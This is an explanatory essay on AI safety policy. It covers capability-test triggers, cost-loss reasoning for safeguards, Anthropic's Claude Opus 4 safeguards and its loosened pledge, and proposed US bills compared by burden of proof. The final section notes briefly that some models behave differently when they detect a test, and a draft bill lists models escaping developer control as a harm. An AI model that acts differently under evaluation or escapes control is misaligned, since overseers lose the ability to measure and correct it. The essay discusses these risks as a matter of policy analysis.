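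A test for a dangerous skill has to give warning early enough for the developer to prepare a response. Suppose a model's score on the test doubles every six months and the safeguards take a year to build. The developer must then start building them by the time the score reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If the developer tests only once every six months, the trigger has to be an eighth of that level, because the score could pass the trigger the day after a test and nearly double before the next one.

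Anthropic used a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In a small trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the policy's threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, and it activated the safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed it. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and programs that scan conversations for weapons-related material.

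OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT Agent two months later. Bengio and colleagues say that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

"Cannot rule it out" was a workable standard here because the response cost little compared with the possible loss, although it sounds like the strong precautionary principle, which forbids everything if taken literally. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent half the loss from a $1 trillion pandemic. They would be worth their cost if the chance that someone would use the unprotected model to start one were at least 1 in 10,000. Withholding the model at a cost of $5 billion, if it prevented the same share of the loss, would require a chance of at least 1%. A test result can therefore justify filtering a model's answers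 even when it is too weak to justify withholding the model.

The lack of a disaster cannot show whether the 2025 safeguards were a response to a false alarm, and the same is true of the year 2000 repairs. A later test could show whether the model without safeguards gives novices enough help to matter, but not whether anyone would have tried to use it to cause a disaster.

### The weakened promise to stop

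In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes Anthropic's original 2023 policy as a promise to stop building its models if it could not keep them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop even if its competitors continued. It said it would instead publish regular reports on the risks from its models and its plans for reducing them.

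The cost-loss rule shows why a company might weaken such a promise. In the example above, withholding the model is worthwhile at a probability of 1% if it prevents half the loss. If competitors release equally dangerous models anyway, withholding it may prevent only 1% of the loss, which raises the trigger to 50%. A company that wants to keep selling its models also has a commercial reason to argue that stopping alone would achieve little. A promise to stop would prevent much more of the loss if it bound every developer, which is an argument for making it law.

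Some critics thought the policy focused on the wrong harms from the start. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Both kinds of harm need attention, but they call for different evidence. A company can count chatbot errors and correct them as they occur, but if-then commitments are meant for harms too serious to let happen before acting.

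Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most were voluntary, and a company that can rewrite the trigger for its response may do so just when responding would be expensive. SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see the changes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

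### The burden of proof in the 2026 bills

When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. American proposals of late 2026 differ sharply on this:

| Proposal | What happens before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs government approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet federal standards | Discussion draft in the House |
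| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model; the government may block it | New text published in November |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer may release the model unless the government persuades a court to block it | Never introduced; Anthropic says it will revise it |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a regulator who can't decide whether a model is safe can withhold approval, so uncertainty delays the model's release. The burden on developers depends on the standard for approval. They couldn't release any model if they had to rule out every danger.

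Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill among members of Congress when *Politico* published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model met these conditions, and the developer could go ahead until it did.

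In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. That would mean counting *C* but not *L*.

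Requiring the danger to be "imminent" is a further problem. An amateur who gets help from a model may need months to make a weapon, so the danger may not be imminent on release day. But if anyone can download the model's files, release day is the deadline for a decision, because nobody can recall the copies. The requirement is less of a problem for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, since the company can switch it off later.

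A fixed standard of proof also suits some sizes of loss better than others. Suppose the court had to find a catastrophe more likely than not before blocking a model. That 50% threshold is right for a $1 billion loss if blocking the model costs $500 million, but for a $1 trillion loss it is right only if blocking costs $500 billion. The draft sets a minimum size for the harm but, as described, does not lower the standard of proof for larger harms.

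The best argument for making the government go to court to block a model is that officials who didn't have to prove anything could misuse that power, for example to punish a company they dislike. Even Hashim, who considers the draft much too weak, thinks it reflects Anthropic's experience of being "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Requiring a judge's approval would guard against that. But a bill could keep that requirement and still lower the standard of proof, or let the government impose a short halt while the court decides.

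Anthropic's position has since changed. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted because its newest ideas were hard to put into legal language, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). In early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that the passage overriding state laws had been too broad. He backed mandatory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees and the power to block models on safety grounds, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He also supported a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. These commitments do not specify who would have to prove that a model should be blocked.

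None of the proposals is law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but that the White House may resist. Bills not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

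Delay could matter as much as the burden of proof. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. According to the paper, some people think recursive self-improvement could arrive by the summer of 2027. If they are right, the government would have to rely on the bill's emergency power to halt models, which would take effect almost immediately.

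### Where the comparison with asteroids fails

The asteroid thresholds of 1% and 10% work because several centres can calculate a probability from the same observations and get similar answers. For AI there is no agreed probability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with good records on other questions gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The specialists' estimate would have met a 1% threshold for action, but the forecasters' would not. Triggers based on test results avoid this problem only because they leave open how likely a capable model is to cause a catastrophe.

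The timing of a possible AI catastrophe is also unknown. Astronomers knew that asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth on 22 December 2032, so engineers could count back to the last useful launch date. Legislators can't count back from a catastrophe that might come in one year, in thirty, or never, but they can estimate how long their own response will take. If a regulator needs two years to hire experts and write standards, starting that work early keeps stricter rules available whenever the evidence comes, without committing anyone to adopt them.

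The largest difference between AI risk and an asteroid threat is that responding to AI risk changes the hazard in ways that are hard to predict. Deflecting an asteroid can go wrong, but engineers can calculate where a given push would send it. A rule that slows one AI company may lead others to slow down too, or may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Strict penalties for dangerous test results could make companies test less. Observation can also affect the hazard, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

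People can also decide not to build a dangerous AI system, an option they lack with asteroids. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Forecasters of AI risk therefore have to state which choices they assume. An estimate of 10% might mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after allowing for laws that the estimate itself might help to pass. A government deciding whether to act needs to know the probability with and without its response.
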